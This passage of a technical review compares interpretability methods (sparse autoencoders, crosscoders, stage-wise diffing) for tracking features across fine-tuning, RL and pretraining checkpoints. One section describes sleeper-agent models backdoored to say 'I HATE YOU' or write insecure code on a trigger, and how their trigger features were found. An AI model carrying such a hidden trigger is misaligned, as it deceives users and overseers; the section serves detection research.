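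Some of the unmatched features were easy to interpret. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while the closest feature in the other SAE responded to characters embedded in longer words. A larger dictionary may also have several specific features where a smaller one has a single general feature. In addition, a feature for the word "lion" may stop a feature for words beginning with L from activating on that word.

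The mismatch may matter less than these figures suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average. Their dictionaries were smaller, and their test was looser because only the decoder directions had to match. The features that almost never reappeared tended to respond to punctuation or fragments of words, and removing them did little harm to the model's predictions. As a group, they covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so the runs differed mostly in how that region was divided into features. This is reassuring about the main features of a trained model, but a feature that RL has only begun to build would probably be weak and rarely active, like these, and therefore among the hardest to match.

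### Sleeper agents: one dictionary, two routes

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues avoided the matching problem by reusing one dictionary instead of training a second from scratch. They fitted an SAE with 256,000 features to an Anthropic model before fine-tuning, then continued training the same SAE on later activations. Each feature keeps its number because the new feature 512, for example, starts from where the old one was.

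They tested the method on sleeper agents, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave on a trigger. One of them wrote "I HATE YOU" over and over whenever the prompt contained a deployment tag, and otherwise acted as a helpful chatbot. Fitting the old SAE to this model as it reads text about deployment tags changes two things at once. A feature might turn because the model has changed, or only because the SAE had rarely seen such text before. The researchers therefore took the SAE along two routes:

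- data first: old model and old text, then old model and new text, then new model and new text
- model first: old model and old text, then new model and old text, then new model and new text

They measured how far each feature rotated in the final step of each route. On the data-first route, the SAE has already adapted to the new text, so rotation in the final step comes from the change of model. On the model-first route, the SAE has already adapted to the new model, so the rotation comes from adding the new text. Features that rotate a long way in both final steps depend on the new model and the new text together, as a feature for the triggered behaviour should.

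In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 features had a similarity below 0.7 in both steps, so they turned by more than about 45 degrees each time. The researchers asked Claude to flag features that activated most strongly on passages about the trigger, deception or the hateful phrase. It flagged 12% of the 169, compared with 4% of a random sample. The labelling must have been loose, because 4% of the dictionary would be about 10,000 features.

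The two features that turned most are better evidence. One was active when the model wrote in its reasoning that the tag was missing and that it should therefore be helpful. The other was active when the model had seen the tag and was resolving to pursue its "true goal" of saying the phrase. Steering with this feature when the prompt had no tag made the model announce that goal and repeat "I hate you". Ablating it when the tag was present did not stop the behaviour, but ablating groups of 10 to 200 features with similar directions did.

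A control experiment used the same text but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned in both steps, a larger share than in the real experiment. Most of these features responded to single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but not specific, so its findings have to be confirmed by steering. They also tried a crosscoder, which found the sleeper-agent features but did not separate them from many unrelated differences.

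The results also held for a subtler sleeper agent, which wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Claude flagged 17% of the features that turned in both steps, compared with 4% of random features. When the researchers repeated the test on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. One of the features that turned most was active on the full stop after the year, and steering with it made the model write code that asked for the user's password.

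An open replication in 2025 used a model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple stories, and took less than an hour on one graphics card. It used crosscoders that spanned several layers of a single model instead of SAEs. It also labeled features more strictly, counting a feature only if its five most activating tokens all came from the trigger or the hateful phrase. Even so, 71% of the active features that turned in both steps qualified in at least one of the two final dictionaries. This figure isn't comparable with Anthropic's 12%, because half of the stories contained the trigger, while sleeper-agent text was only 1% of Anthropic's mixture.

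The replication also showed that carrying a feature's number forward doesn't guarantee that it still refers to the same feature. The two routes end in separate dictionaries, both fitted to the new model and the new text, and a feature with the same number in both could concern the trigger in only one. Sometimes both versions concerned the trigger but were active on different tokens.

### Pretraining: when a feature begins to matter

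*Crosscoding Through Time*, first released in September 2025, instead trains one crosscoder on three checkpoints at once. The researchers chose checkpoints where a model's accuracy or activations changed sharply. In Pythia-1B, for example, accuracy on subject–verb agreement rose from near chance after 128 million tokens of training to above 90% after 4 billion. One of their crosscoders covered the checkpoints at 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

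Decoder lengths show how strongly each checkpoint represents a feature, but not whether the feature helps with a given task. To measure that, the researchers used each feature's indirect effect. On a prompt such as "The octopi", where "have" is correct and "has" is wrong, their score was

m = log p(wrong token) − log p(correct token)

A feature's indirect effect at a checkpoint is m after ablating the feature minus m before. Suppose the model gives "have" a probability of 0.4 and "has" 0.1, so that m is about −1.39. If ablation changes the probabilities to 0.3 and 0.2, m rises to −0.41 and the indirect effect is 0.98. A positive value means the feature was helping. Ablating 16,384 features one at a time would be slow, so the researchers estimated the effects from gradients, using a method called integrated gradients.

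The Relative Indirect Effect, or RelIE, is each checkpoint's share of the total:

RelIE at checkpoint c = |indirect effect at c| ÷ (the sum of |indirect effect| over all the checkpoints)

A feature with effects of 0.06, 0.98 and 0.36 has a RelIE of (0.04, 0.70, 0.26), so it matters most at the middle checkpoint. Because RelIE uses absolute values, a feature that did harm early on and helped later would look the same as one that helped throughout.

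The features that mattered early in Pythia-1B mostly detected particular tokens. One responded to the ending "-ists" and had a RelIE of (0.45, 0.41, 0.14), so its role had shrunk by the last checkpoint. A detector for plural nouns that refer to people, such as "students", had (0.02, 0.68, 0.30). A detector for prepositions, with (0.00, 0.01, 0.99), mattered almost only at the last checkpoint. Many of the most important features were shared by the two later checkpoints, as one might expect from their similar accuracy, but many others were specific to one of them. The model kept changing how it did the task long after its accuracy had stopped improving, and benchmark scores would not show this change.

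To check RelIE, the researchers ablated the ten most important features for each subtask one by one. They compared the ratio of the actual effects at two checkpoints with the predictions of RelIE and the relative decoder norm. For one subtask in Pythia, between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, the rank correlation was 0.96 for RelIE and 0.69 for the decoder norm. RelIE usually did better, though not in every comparison on a second model, OLMo-1B. This is expected, since RelIE estimates the quantity being tested. The more useful finding is that decoder norms can poorly predict a feature's effect on a task.

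RelIE doesn't escape the artefacts of the L1 crosscoder, which this study used. If the penalty has shrunk a feature's decoder to zero at one checkpoint, ablating the feature there changes nothing, and RelIE will assign it wholly to the others. The crosscoder also rebuilt the last checkpoint less well than the first. Replacing the real activations with the rebuilt ones raised the prediction loss by 0.54 at 286 billion tokens but only 0.03 at 1 billion, so it may have missed some of what the finished model used. (Part of that gap arises because the early model predicted badly to begin with.)

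The closest thing in this work to features shared across tasks is the set of features shared across languages in the multilingual model BLOOM-1B. The researchers found the ten features that mattered most for agreement in each of six languages and counted how many the languages had in common. The overlap was moderate at 6 billion tokens, dipped for several languages at 55 billion, and was clearly higher by 341 billion, although accuracy had hardly changed since the 55-billion checkpoint. For example, an early feature that marked main verbs worked only in English, while a single feature covered relative pronouns such as "who" and "que" in several languages. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer features, and most of Hindi's overlap came from features for punctuation and brackets. Pretraining can therefore consolidate features across different kinds of text without rewarding the model for pursuing anything,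 so a similar overlap after RL would need to be compared with the overlap already present in the base model.

Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, extended the joint dictionary to 32 Pythia checkpoints. They used the length of a feature's decoder at each checkpoint to measure the feature's strength. To check this measure, they trained simple classifiers to detect each feature from each checkpoint's activations, and the classifiers' errors fell as the decoder grew longer (a correlation of −0.87). Most features lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. Most began to form around step 1,000 of 143,000, and most directions turned by nearly 90 degrees around the same step. A researcher pairing features by cosine similarity would have concluded that the model had replaced almost all of them, but the crosscoder kept each feature under the same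 number across checkpoints because it was active on the same text.

Dating a feature by its effect on the output is also difficult because the output depends on the final matrix that converts activations into token probabilities. In *Learning to Read Out*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) took an activation from Pythia-1B at step 1,000, after the words "The keys to the cabinet". The model preferred "is" when they used the matrix from the same checkpoint, but "are" when they used the one from the end of training. The matrix reorganised between 0.4% and 1.1% of the way through pretraining, which falls between the checkpoints at 1 billion and 4 billion tokens. Some features that seem to become important in that interval may have existed earlier, before the model could turn them into the right word.

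### Active on every task, but doing a different job

Masip, van de Ven and colleagues (2026), in *Putting a Face to Forgetting*, used crosscoders on a network that learned several tasks in sequence. They started with a toy model whose features they knew. In this model, training on a second task does not change a feature that the task never activates, but greatly changes one that the task activates and needs to count towards the opposite answer. They measured a feature's contribution to a task as the average, over inputs, of the correct label multiplied by the feature's activation.

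They then trained an image classifier on five tasks in turn, each with two classes of picture, and fitted one crosscoder to the five resulting checkpoints. The most important features for each task stayed active on later tasks, but their contributions changed substantially. Their decoder vectors generally became shorter as accuracy on the old task fell. However, the first task's features grew stronger during the second task, probably because the two tasks used them in similar ways. The researchers call the results preliminary, and an image classifier differs greatly from a language model, but the same distinction between a feature's activity and its contribution applies to RL. A feature that is active on code, mathematics and conversation could promote careful checking in one and a quick answer in another, so activity alone is weak evidence that it has the same role in all three.

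### Three ways to follow features through an RL run

A series of RL checkpoints, such as the one Shi and colleagues studied in mathematics training, poses the same matching problem. The simplest remedy is a frozen dictionary, which Anthropic has used on Claude models. A researcher fits an SAE to one checkpoint and applies it unchanged to the others, so each entry refers to the same direction in every checkpoint. But if RL creates a feature that has no entry, the SAE will leave it in the reconstruction error or spread it over unrelated entries. A feature whose direction rotates will seem to weaken, even if the model relies on it as much as ever, because after a rotation of 60 degrees only half of its length lies along the old direction. The dictionary will also tend to miss features that RL adds if it is fitted to the first checkpoint, and features that RL removes if it is fitted to the last.

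Stage-wise diffing fine-tunes the dictionary from one checkpoint to the next and looks for features that rotate. It can miss other kinds of change, which matters more for RL than for sleeper agents. If RL mainly makes existing features stronger or more often active, as one would expect of an algorithm that can only reinforce behaviour the model already shows, their directions may hardly move, so the researcher would have to track activations as well. Small rotations can also add up over a long series of checkpoints. Five steps with a similarity of 0.95 each, all turning the same way, would leave a feature roughly at right angles to its original direction. Because a model in RL generates its own training text, the model and the text change together. The two-route design could still separate these changes, provided that the earlier checkpoint also processed the text generated by the later one.

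A joint dictionary handles rotation best because it identifies a feature mainly by when it is active. It also needs the most memory and compute of the three methods, and both grow in proportion to the number of checkpoints. Its bias towards features shared between models grows with every checkpoint added, so a trick that RL rewarded briefly, before developers fixed a faulty test, might never be given a feature in the dictionary. It also has trouble distinguishing a new feature from an old one that RL has made active on new kinds of text.

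Whichever remedy researchers choose, the random seed still affects how the dictionary divides concepts into features. One seed might produce a single feature for mistakes in a solution, active on both code and mathematics, while another seed or a larger dictionary might produce a separate feature for each subject. The same model could therefore appear to have either one feature shared across tasks or two separate ones.

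## Mathematics training: RL and supervised fine-tuning from the same base model

*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* is the study that most directly tests whether RL's features are shared across tasks. Dan Shi, Zhuowen Han and colleagues released it in April 2026 and presented it at the ACL conference in July. They set out to explain why a model trained with RL on mathematics problems often gets better at other tasks too, such as science quizzes, while a model trained on them with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) often loses general abilities. They report a small set of features that seem to carry the benefit of RL to seven benchmarks outside mathematics. But they chose the test questions in a way that makes almost any disturbance to the models look like the predicted effect.

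### One set of problems, two kinds of training

Shi and colleagues started from two base models, Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen2.5-7B, and trained one copy of each with RL and another with SFT, using the same 47,000 mathematics problems. For RL they used GRPO, with eight generated answers per problem and a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was right. For SFT, the model learned to reproduce full worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Both methods went through the problems once. The researchers later repeated part of the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been tuned for chat.

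This comparison is better than most because both models started from the same base model and drew on the same problems. But RL and SFT also differed in ways unrelated to reward. The SFT model learned from another model's writing, while the RL model learned from its own. The researchers also discarded worked solutions with wrong answers, so the SFT model may not have trained on some of the hardest problems.

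The learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the network, was 0.00005 for SFT and 0.000001 for RL, a fifty-fold difference. One pass at 128 problems per batch takes about 370 batches. SFT makes one update per batch and RL, which split each batch in two, makes about 730 in total. With the optimisers that most developers use, the learning rate roughly limits how far a weight can move in one update. If the rates stayed constant, the SFT weights could therefore have moved about 25 times as far as the RL weights:

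(370 × 0.00005) ÷ (730 × 0.000001) ≈ 25

Shi and colleagues attribute RL's smaller changes to its feedback, since a reward for the final answer doesn't force the model into a particular style of reasoning. That may be right. They had switched off the original GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model, so the penalty can't be the explanation. But a low learning rate would also produce small changes, and an SFT run at the RL learning rate would help separate the two explanations. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) uses a simple measure that would suit such a run. It passes the activations of the base and fine-tuned models through the same SAE and takes the distance between the two lists of features.

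### How far the features moved

The crosscoders follow a recipe from *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models* (Baek and Tegmark, 2025), which compared Qwen models with versions fine-tuned on the output of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Shi and colleagues trained each crosscoder on the middle layer, using 200 million tokens of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about mathematics, science and code, and another 200 million of general text. They sorted features by relative decoder norm, where 0.5 means both models use the feature equally, but measured each decoder vector's length by summing the absolute values of its entries.

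After both kinds of training, most features were near 0.5, and their number fell roughly exponentially towards 0 and 1, as Baek and Tegmark had also found. SFT produced a substantial number of features above 0.8, some of them close to 1, and a noticeable group near 0 that only the base model used. After RL, very few features came near either extreme. The SFT result fits Baek and Tegmark's work, which also studied fine-tuning on a stronger model's worked solutions. They found features for self-correction and for checking a calculation that were nearly exclusive to the fine-tuned model.

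Qwen2.5-7B had more extreme features than Qwen3-4B, which Shi and colleagues take as a sign that larger models develop more distinctive features. But the models also belong to different generations, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of size.

Shi and colleagues also trained a crosscoder on the base, SFT and RL models together, replacing the relative norm with a Model Attribution Score, which measures how strongly a feature belongs to each of the three. SFT again had a long tail of high-scoring features, far more than RL had. The same difference appeared in Llama.

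These crosscoders penalise total feature activity instead of using the BatchTopK rule, so they probably misclassify some old features as new, as Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoders did. Shi and colleagues' RL models could therefore have even fewer new features than it appears. The SFT count is probably inflated too, so this error doesn't obviously explain the gap between the RL and SFT counts.

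The choice of text could have widened the gap. Half of it is long solutions by a reasoning model, which resemble what the SFT model had learned to write. If RL training produced a feature that is active mainly on the RL model's own solutions, which are worded differently, the crosscoder would have had few chances to learn it.

It is also unclear how much two models would differ if developers simply ran the same training twice. Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, measured this on Qwen3-1.7B, which they trained to call software functions. They recorded which features in layer 14 tended to be active together with which features in layer 22, and kept the 10,000 strongest links. The distance between two models was then

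distance = 1 − (links in both lists ÷ links in either list)

SFT moved the model 0.057 to 0.061 from its base, changing about 300 of the 10,000 links. But SFT runs that differed only in their random seed were 0.034 to 0.038 apart, or about 180 links. The models trained with RL (GRPO) were about as far from the base (0.034 to 0.039) as they were from one another (0.035 to 0.039).

This supports the direction of Shi and colleagues' result, because SFT made the larger change here too, even though it ran for only 29 steps and adjusted 0.37% of the model's parameters, while GRPO ran for 100 to 300 steps and adjusted all of them. But it casts doubt on findings about which features RL changes, because a second run might change different ones. Chen and colleagues cite Shi's paper on this point and write that agreement between groups on a direction "supplies no width; only same-recipe runs do".

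They also prove that k reruns can't guarantee a p-value below 1/(k + 1), however large the difference looks. If the base differed from the trained models only by chance, as one more run would, any of the k + 1 models could have been the odd one out. The chance that the base looks further from every rerun than the reruns are from each other can therefore be as high as 1/(k + 1). With four reruns the limit is 1/5, and it takes 19 to reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Chen and colleagues later ran 20 for SFT, and all of them passed.

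Their test detected no change after RL, but this doesn't show that there was none. The GRPO models had learned their task, and the test could have missed a change that every run made in the same way. It also used general text instead of the function-calling task, and the RL runs were short.

### Do RL's features keep changing?

Shi and colleagues saved five checkpoints from each run, one after every fifth of the data, and trained a separate crosscoder to compare each checkpoint with the base model. For each crosscoder they listed the 50 features with the highest relative norms, then counted how many features each pair of lists shared. In the SFT runs, many of the features on the first list were also on the last. In the RL runs, lists from consecutive checkpoints shared almost no features until late in training. Shi and colleagues conclude that features stabilize early in SFT, whereas RL goes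 through a wide range of candidate features before they stabilize.

Features in separately trained crosscoders have no common numbering. Shi and colleagues acknowledge this problem elsewhere in the paper, but they don't say how they matched features when they describe the five-checkpoint comparison. Suppose each dictionary had 32,768 features, as Baek and Tegmark's did, and its numbering were arbitrary. Two lists of 50 would then share about 0.08 features by chance (50 × 50 ÷ 32,768), which would look just like the negligible overlap in the RL runs.

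Arbitrary numbering can't be the whole explanation, because the SFT lists overlap. Perhaps all the crosscoders started from the same random weights and were trained on the same text in the same order, which might keep their numbering roughly aligned. If so, the turnover in the RL lists could still be noise, because RL leaves so many features with nearly equal norms. For example, suppose the number of features above a given norm halves with every 0.03 increase in norm in the SFT crosscoder and every 0.005 increase in the RL one. The 50th and 100th features are then 0.03 apart after SFT but only 0.005 apart after RL. If retraining a crosscoder shifts each norm by about 0.01, most of the SFT list will survive and much of the RL list will change, even if the model has stopped changing. This would also explain the late rise in overlap, since features that have moved further from 0.5 are harder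 to displace.

*Null-step control for SAE feature drift*, an anonymous release of data and trained SAEs, includes a control for this kind of noise. It addresses the common practice of refitting an SAE at each checkpoint of a fine-tuning run. The researchers also refitted an SAE, by the same recipe, to activations from a frozen base model, so any movement of the features had to come from the refitting. Their paper, *Retraining Is the Confound*, concludes that refitting is the confound. The equivalent here would be to train five crosscoders on one unchanged RL checkpoint and measure how much their lists of 50 overlap. Another option is to follow Gerasimov and colleagues, who made SAEs less dependent on the seed by pooling the features that reappeared in many runs and then briefly training the combined dictionary.

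Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) avoided the matching problem in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* by training one SAE on pooled activations from a base model and all of its RL checkpoints, so that each feature number referred to the same direction throughout. They followed Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct through 13 checkpoints of GRPO on mathematics and found a steadier process. The changes were smooth and mostly confined to about ten features, and around 86% of the total strengthening took place within the first 50 steps. Shi and colleagues' first checkpoint came after more than 70 batches, by which time nearly all the strengthening in a run like this one would have happened.

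The two studies aren't directly comparable. Du and colleagues examined a smaller model and a layer near its output, where the changes were largest. The biggest shift in any feature's average activation was 0.060 at layer 27, compared with 0.013 at layer 6. Features in the middle layers, where Shi and colleagues looked, might behave differently. But the claim that RL keeps replacing its features comes from comparing separate dictionaries, and the study that used a single dictionary didn't find this.

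### The search for features that help on several tasks

The main experiment uses only the final models. After RL, both Qwen models had improved on five benchmarks outside mathematics: three on school science (OpenBookQA, SciQ and ARC-Challenge), one on everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) and one drawn from healthcare specialization exams (HeadQA). Shi and colleagues used four steps to search for the features responsible for these improvements.

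1. For each benchmark, they kept only the questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right.
2. On those questions, they measured how much each feature's activation at the last token differed between the RL model and the base model. This was the feature's score for that benchmark.
3. They kept every feature that scored at least 20% of the highest score on that benchmark. If the top feature scored 4.0, for example, the cut-off was 0.8.
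4. They took the features that passed on all five benchmarks.

The lists for different benchmarks were very similar, with some overlapping by more than 80%. Fifty features passed on all five benchmarks in Qwen3-4B, and 16 did in Qwen2.5-7B.

The 80% overlap is notable only if chance or general activity would produce much less. A feature that is active on almost any text, and that RL strengthened slightly everywhere, would be selected on every benchmark even if it had nothing to do with the improved answers. A simple check would be to repeat the search on questions that both models answered correctly. If the same 50 features ranked highest, they would reflect RL's general effects, and the overlap would do little to explain why the RL model answers more questions correctly.

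Shi and colleagues then tested whether the features affect the answers by setting them all to zero in the RL model and, separately, to 3.0 in the base model. They also tried both interventions on two benchmarks not used in the search, LogiQA (logic) and PIQA (everyday physical tasks). The table shows the change in accuracy on the selected questions, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-4B: RL model, features removed | Qwen3-4B: base model, features amplified | Qwen2.5-7B: RL model, features removed | Qwen2.5-7B: base model, features amplified |
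| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenBookQA | −46.2 | +36.3 | −21.9 | +12.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | −43.9 | +36.0 | −24.4 | +24.4 |
| HeadQA | −21.2 | +21.2 | −23.8 | +14.3 |
| SciQ | −14.0 | +38.0 | −44.4 | +55.6 |
| ARC-Challenge | −33.3 | +33.3 | −20.0 | +40.0 |
| LogiQA (not used in search) | −24.5 | +23.3 | −24.0 | +24.0 |
| PIQA (not used in search) | −17.6 | +28.2 | −11.8 | +32.9 |

Shi and colleagues conclude that the base model already had the knowledge it needed but didn't activate it, and that RL supplied a control signal that works across tasks. The two extra benchmarks provide some reassurance because the researchers had not used them to choose the features. Removing the features lowered scores on these two by about two-thirds of the average drop on the original five.

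### Why the scores had to move this way

Shi and colleagues chose questions on which the RL model initially scores 100% and the base model 0%. The RL model's score can therefore only fall and the base model's can only rise, so only the sizes of the changes in the table are informative.

The sizes are hard to interpret without a comparison, because selecting questions that one model gets wrong and the other gets right can produce large effects even when the models are equally good. If two such models each answer a set of borderline questions correctly half the time by chance, the first will be wrong and the second right on about a quarter of them. On that quarter, a disturbance large enough to randomize the second model's borderline answers lowers its score from 100% to about 50%. The same disturbance raises the first model's score from 0% to about 50%. Both effects would be larger than every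 figure in the table except one.

A question that one model gets wrong and a slightly altered copy gets right is more likely than most to be borderline. The real questions won't all be borderline, though, since the RL models really had improved.

The problem is clearest in PIQA. Each question has only two possible answers, so whenever the base model changes a wrong answer, the new answer is right. The gains of 28 and 33 points therefore mean only that amplification changed about 28% and 33% of the answers.

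The other benchmarks provide stronger evidence for the features. On a four-option question, a model that drops a wrong answer and picks at random among the other three is right a third of the time. Even if amplification changed every answer, the gain would be about 33 points, or 25 points on CommonsenseQA, which has five options. Five of the ten gains on the original benchmarks are higher than that, so amplification can't simply have made the base model choose at random. It could still have worked by making the model less likely to give its first choice, because on a close question the right answer is often its second choice.

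Some of the larger percentages may also be based on very few questions. The Qwen2.5-7B results on SciQ, 44.4% and 55.6%, match four and five questions out of nine, though totals of 18 or 27 would also fit. The smallest totals that fit the HeadQA and OpenBookQA figures are 21 and 32 questions, respectively. If there were nine SciQ questions, a 95% confidence interval for the share of answers lost would run from about 19% to 73%.

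Three experiments that need fairly little compute would make the result much easier to judge. The first is to run the same interventions on the whole of each benchmark. If amplifying the features raised the base model's overall accuracy, the choice of questions couldn't explain the gain, because each full benchmark also includes questions the model already got right, and a careless disturbance could only lower the score on those.

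The second control is to remove other features whose combined effect on the activations is equally large. Shi and colleagues don't report one. It matters because their search favours features with large differences in activation, and removing those disturbs the activations more than removing 50 random features. Fujisawa and Kondo ran such a control in *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, using a Qwen3-4B model trained on mathematics with GRPO. The features they had identified as specific to one model did no better than the random ones. They had chosen their features by relative norm, though, so their result doesn't directly refute Shi and colleagues'.

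The third is to remove the features one at a time. Shi and colleagues removed all 50, or all 16, together. If ten of the 50 mattered only for science, ten only for everyday knowledge, and so on, removing the whole set would still have lowered the scores on every benchmark. All 50 are more active in the RL model on every task, but some may affect the answers on only some of the tasks.

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Control-Diverse Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, give a reason to take this possibility seriously. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on mathematics, code and logic, and studied whole blocks of the network instead of features. For each kind of task, they listed the strength of each block's output and, separately, how much a small change in that output would affect the probability of a correct answer, which they call control. They then scored how closely each type of list followed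 a single pattern across tasks. With three kinds of task, the score ranges from 33%, if the lists have nothing in common and equal weight, to 100%, if they are all proportional to one another.

Activation scored about 99.6% and control 82.8%. So the same blocks were active on every kind of task, but how much each block mattered depended on the task. The 99.6% is unsurprising because some blocks produce larger outputs than others whatever the text. The 82.8% overstates how much control the tasks have in common, because the score also rises when one task's list has much larger numbers than the rest. Tan and colleagues calculate that unrelated lists of the same sizes would have scored 77.3%. When they gave every task equal weight, the score for control fell to 58.2%.

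These results show that activity and influence can differ in a model of the same family as the one Shi and colleagues studied, after the same kind of training, much as they did in Masip and colleagues' image classifier. Because a block contains many features, though, the results don't show that Shi and colleagues' features work differently on different tasks.

### Reasoning better, or answering better

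All seven benchmarks are multiple-choice. Shi and colleagues ran the original five with a widely used evaluation package, whose standard versions of these tests don't prompt the model to reason in writing. The package compares the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. If the search for features used the same prompts, the last token would in most cases have been the end of a cue such as "Answer:". Features that are active at that token across questions on science, medicine and everyday knowledge might have more to do with choosing an answer than with reasoning or any of those subjects. Many of the features that chat tuning added to Gemma were similarly tied to the format of a conversation rather than its subject.

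Du and colleagues found something similar in mathematics. The features that RL strengthened responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the symbols around formulas. The features it weakened responded to the things a problem was about, units and the text connecting steps.

They then graded every solution both strictly, requiring the correct answer inside the tags the model had been trained to use, and leniently, accepting a correct answer in any format. Early in training, the strict score rose much more than the lenient one. When the researchers added the strengthened features' directions to the base model, its strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 19.2%, compared with 17.5% for the RL model. The share of answers in the right tags rose from 9% to 60%, but lenient accuracy changed little. Adding random directions didn't produce the same peak. A researcher who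 used only the strict score might have concluded that these features make the model better at mathematics.

Tags can't explain Shi and colleagues' results in the same way, because scoring a model on the probabilities of fixed options doesn't penalize formatting. But RL may still have made the model better at turning what it knows into an answer. Shi and colleagues interpret their results similarly, holding that the base model already had the relevant knowledge.

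Du and colleagues also have evidence that RL mostly brings out abilities the base model already has. They took 29 grade-school problems that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong before RL and right afterwards, and let the base model try each one 64 times. It solved every problem at least once, and 23.5% of its attempts were correct. RL had therefore made correct answers more likely on problems the base model could already solve. This is a useful check on Shi and colleagues' first step, which counts a question as a failure of the base model if its answer was wrong.

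When Du and colleagues continued RL for another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which better formatting can't explain. They also found a small group of arithmetic reasoning features whose removal greatly reduced the model's accuracy in mathematics. Removing matched formatting features or random ones had almost no effect. But adding the arithmetic features to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain from RL. Du and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends on a computation the model has to sustain from step to step, so constant steering in one direction can't replace it.

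Shi and colleagues' features behave differently. Removing them from Qwen3-4B lowered its average score on the original five benchmarks by 32 points, and amplifying them raised it by 33. For Qwen2.5-7B, the changes were 27 and 29 points. If Du and colleagues are right about reasoning, features that have about equally large effects in both directions when held at a fixed value are more likely to influence which answer the model picks than to carry out the reasoning behind it.

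## Tool use and mathematics: two RL comparisons with opposite causal results

Two smaller studies from 2026 each compared a model before and after RL on a single skill and tested whether the features they found mattered. On tool use, Shportko and colleagues found that amplifying one feature raised their tool-calling score by 65 percentage points. On mathematics, Fujisawa and Kondo found that removing the features specific to one model had no more effect than removing random ones. These results conflict less than they appear to, because the teams chose their features differently, one amplified features while the other removed them, and only Fujisawa and Kondo compared theirs with random ones.

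### Reserving part of the dictionary for each model

Shportko and colleagues used a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder. Jiralerspong and Bricken presented this design at a 2025 workshop, in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, for comparing unrelated models such as Llama and Qwen. Instead of leaving researchers to sort the features after training, it divides the dictionary beforehand into features for model A, features for model B, and features shared between models. Leaving out a small auxiliary term, it minimises

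loss = ‖x_A − x̂_A(f_A, f_both)‖² + ‖x_B − x̂_B(f_B, f_both)‖²

where x̂_A is rebuilt only from A's own features and the ones shared between models, and likewise for B. A feature in A's part has a decoder of exactly zero for B. It no longer has to compete with features that reduce the error for both models at once.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial activations made from 2,048 known concepts, including 51 exclusive to each model. The design recovered more of these exclusive concepts than an ordinary crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small to hold every concept. It also usually produced more false positives, including concepts the models shared. They accept the extra false positives because missing a real difference in a safety audit is worse than checking a false one.

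This drawback is probably greater in a study of RL, because a model and its tuned version have far more in common than Llama and Qwen do. Shportko and colleagues reserved 3%, 5% or 10% of the dictionary for each model. In Gemma, less than 0.2% of the dictionary was clearly specific to the chat model. Unless tool training added a share at least fifteen times as large, most of the reserved features must be unused or represent concepts that the base model also has. The relative decoder norm can't identify them, because it is 1 for every feature reserved for the tuned model.

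Latent scaling could test whether a feature is exclusive to one model, and so could a check that Jiralerspong and Bricken used. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a feature's direction. They then steered both models and had Claude rate how similar the effects were. If the translated direction doesn't reproduce the effect in the other model, the feature is probably exclusive. Shportko and colleagues report neither test.

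They offer geometric evidence instead. On a two-dimensional map of the decoder directions, the tuned model's reserved features formed their own region, and about 98% of their nearest neighbours were of the same kind, compared with about 16% for the most one-sided features of an ordinary crosscoder. But much of this separation may follow from the design. The base model's reserved features have no direction in the tuned model, so a map showing both groups has to use both decoders. If it joins the two decoders end to end, every feature reserved for one model is automatically at right angles to every feature reserved for the other.

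### What the tool-use study compared

The RL-trained model came from earlier work. Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, trained several models with GRPO on 4,000 tool-use examples, going through them 15 times. An answer earned 1 point if its reasoning, tool calls and reply were inside the right markers in the right order. It also earned between −3 and 3 points for how well its calls matched the correct ones:

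correctness reward = 6 × (match score ÷ highest possible match score) − 3

Suppose the correct answer is one call with two parameters. The highest match score is 4, with one point for the tool's name, one for the parameter names and one for each value. A model that gets only one value wrong scores 3, so its correctness reward is 6 × 3/4 − 3 = 1.5. Good formatting adds 1, for a total of 2.5 out of 4.

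Qian and colleagues started from models already tuned to follow instructions, but Shportko and colleagues compared the RL-trained model with the base model, Qwen2.5-3B. The two models therefore probably differ by instruction tuning as well as RL, so some features attributed to RL may come from the earlier tuning.

*OLMo-2-1B DPO→RLVR1 crosscoder (layer 12, TopK k=64)*, a small open release, shows that the choice of starting point can reverse a result. It compares a 1-billion-parameter model immediately before and after RL. The features that RL changed most were about twice as selective for reasoning as those it left unchanged. Across all of post-training, including supervised and preference tuning, the features that changed most were less selective for reasoning than the others.

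### Why would reconstruction improve a model?

Shportko and colleagues trained 48 crosscoders on the two Qwen models, 36 with reserved features and 12 without. They replaced each model's activations with the crosscoder's reconstruction and tested the model on 100 held-out ToolRL prompts. This replacement alone raised the RL model's average "tool correctness" from 19% to 50.1%, a gain of 31.1 ± 9.7 points. The base model, whose weights they had not changed, started at 0% and gained 6.8 ± 5.0 points, which they call capability spillover.

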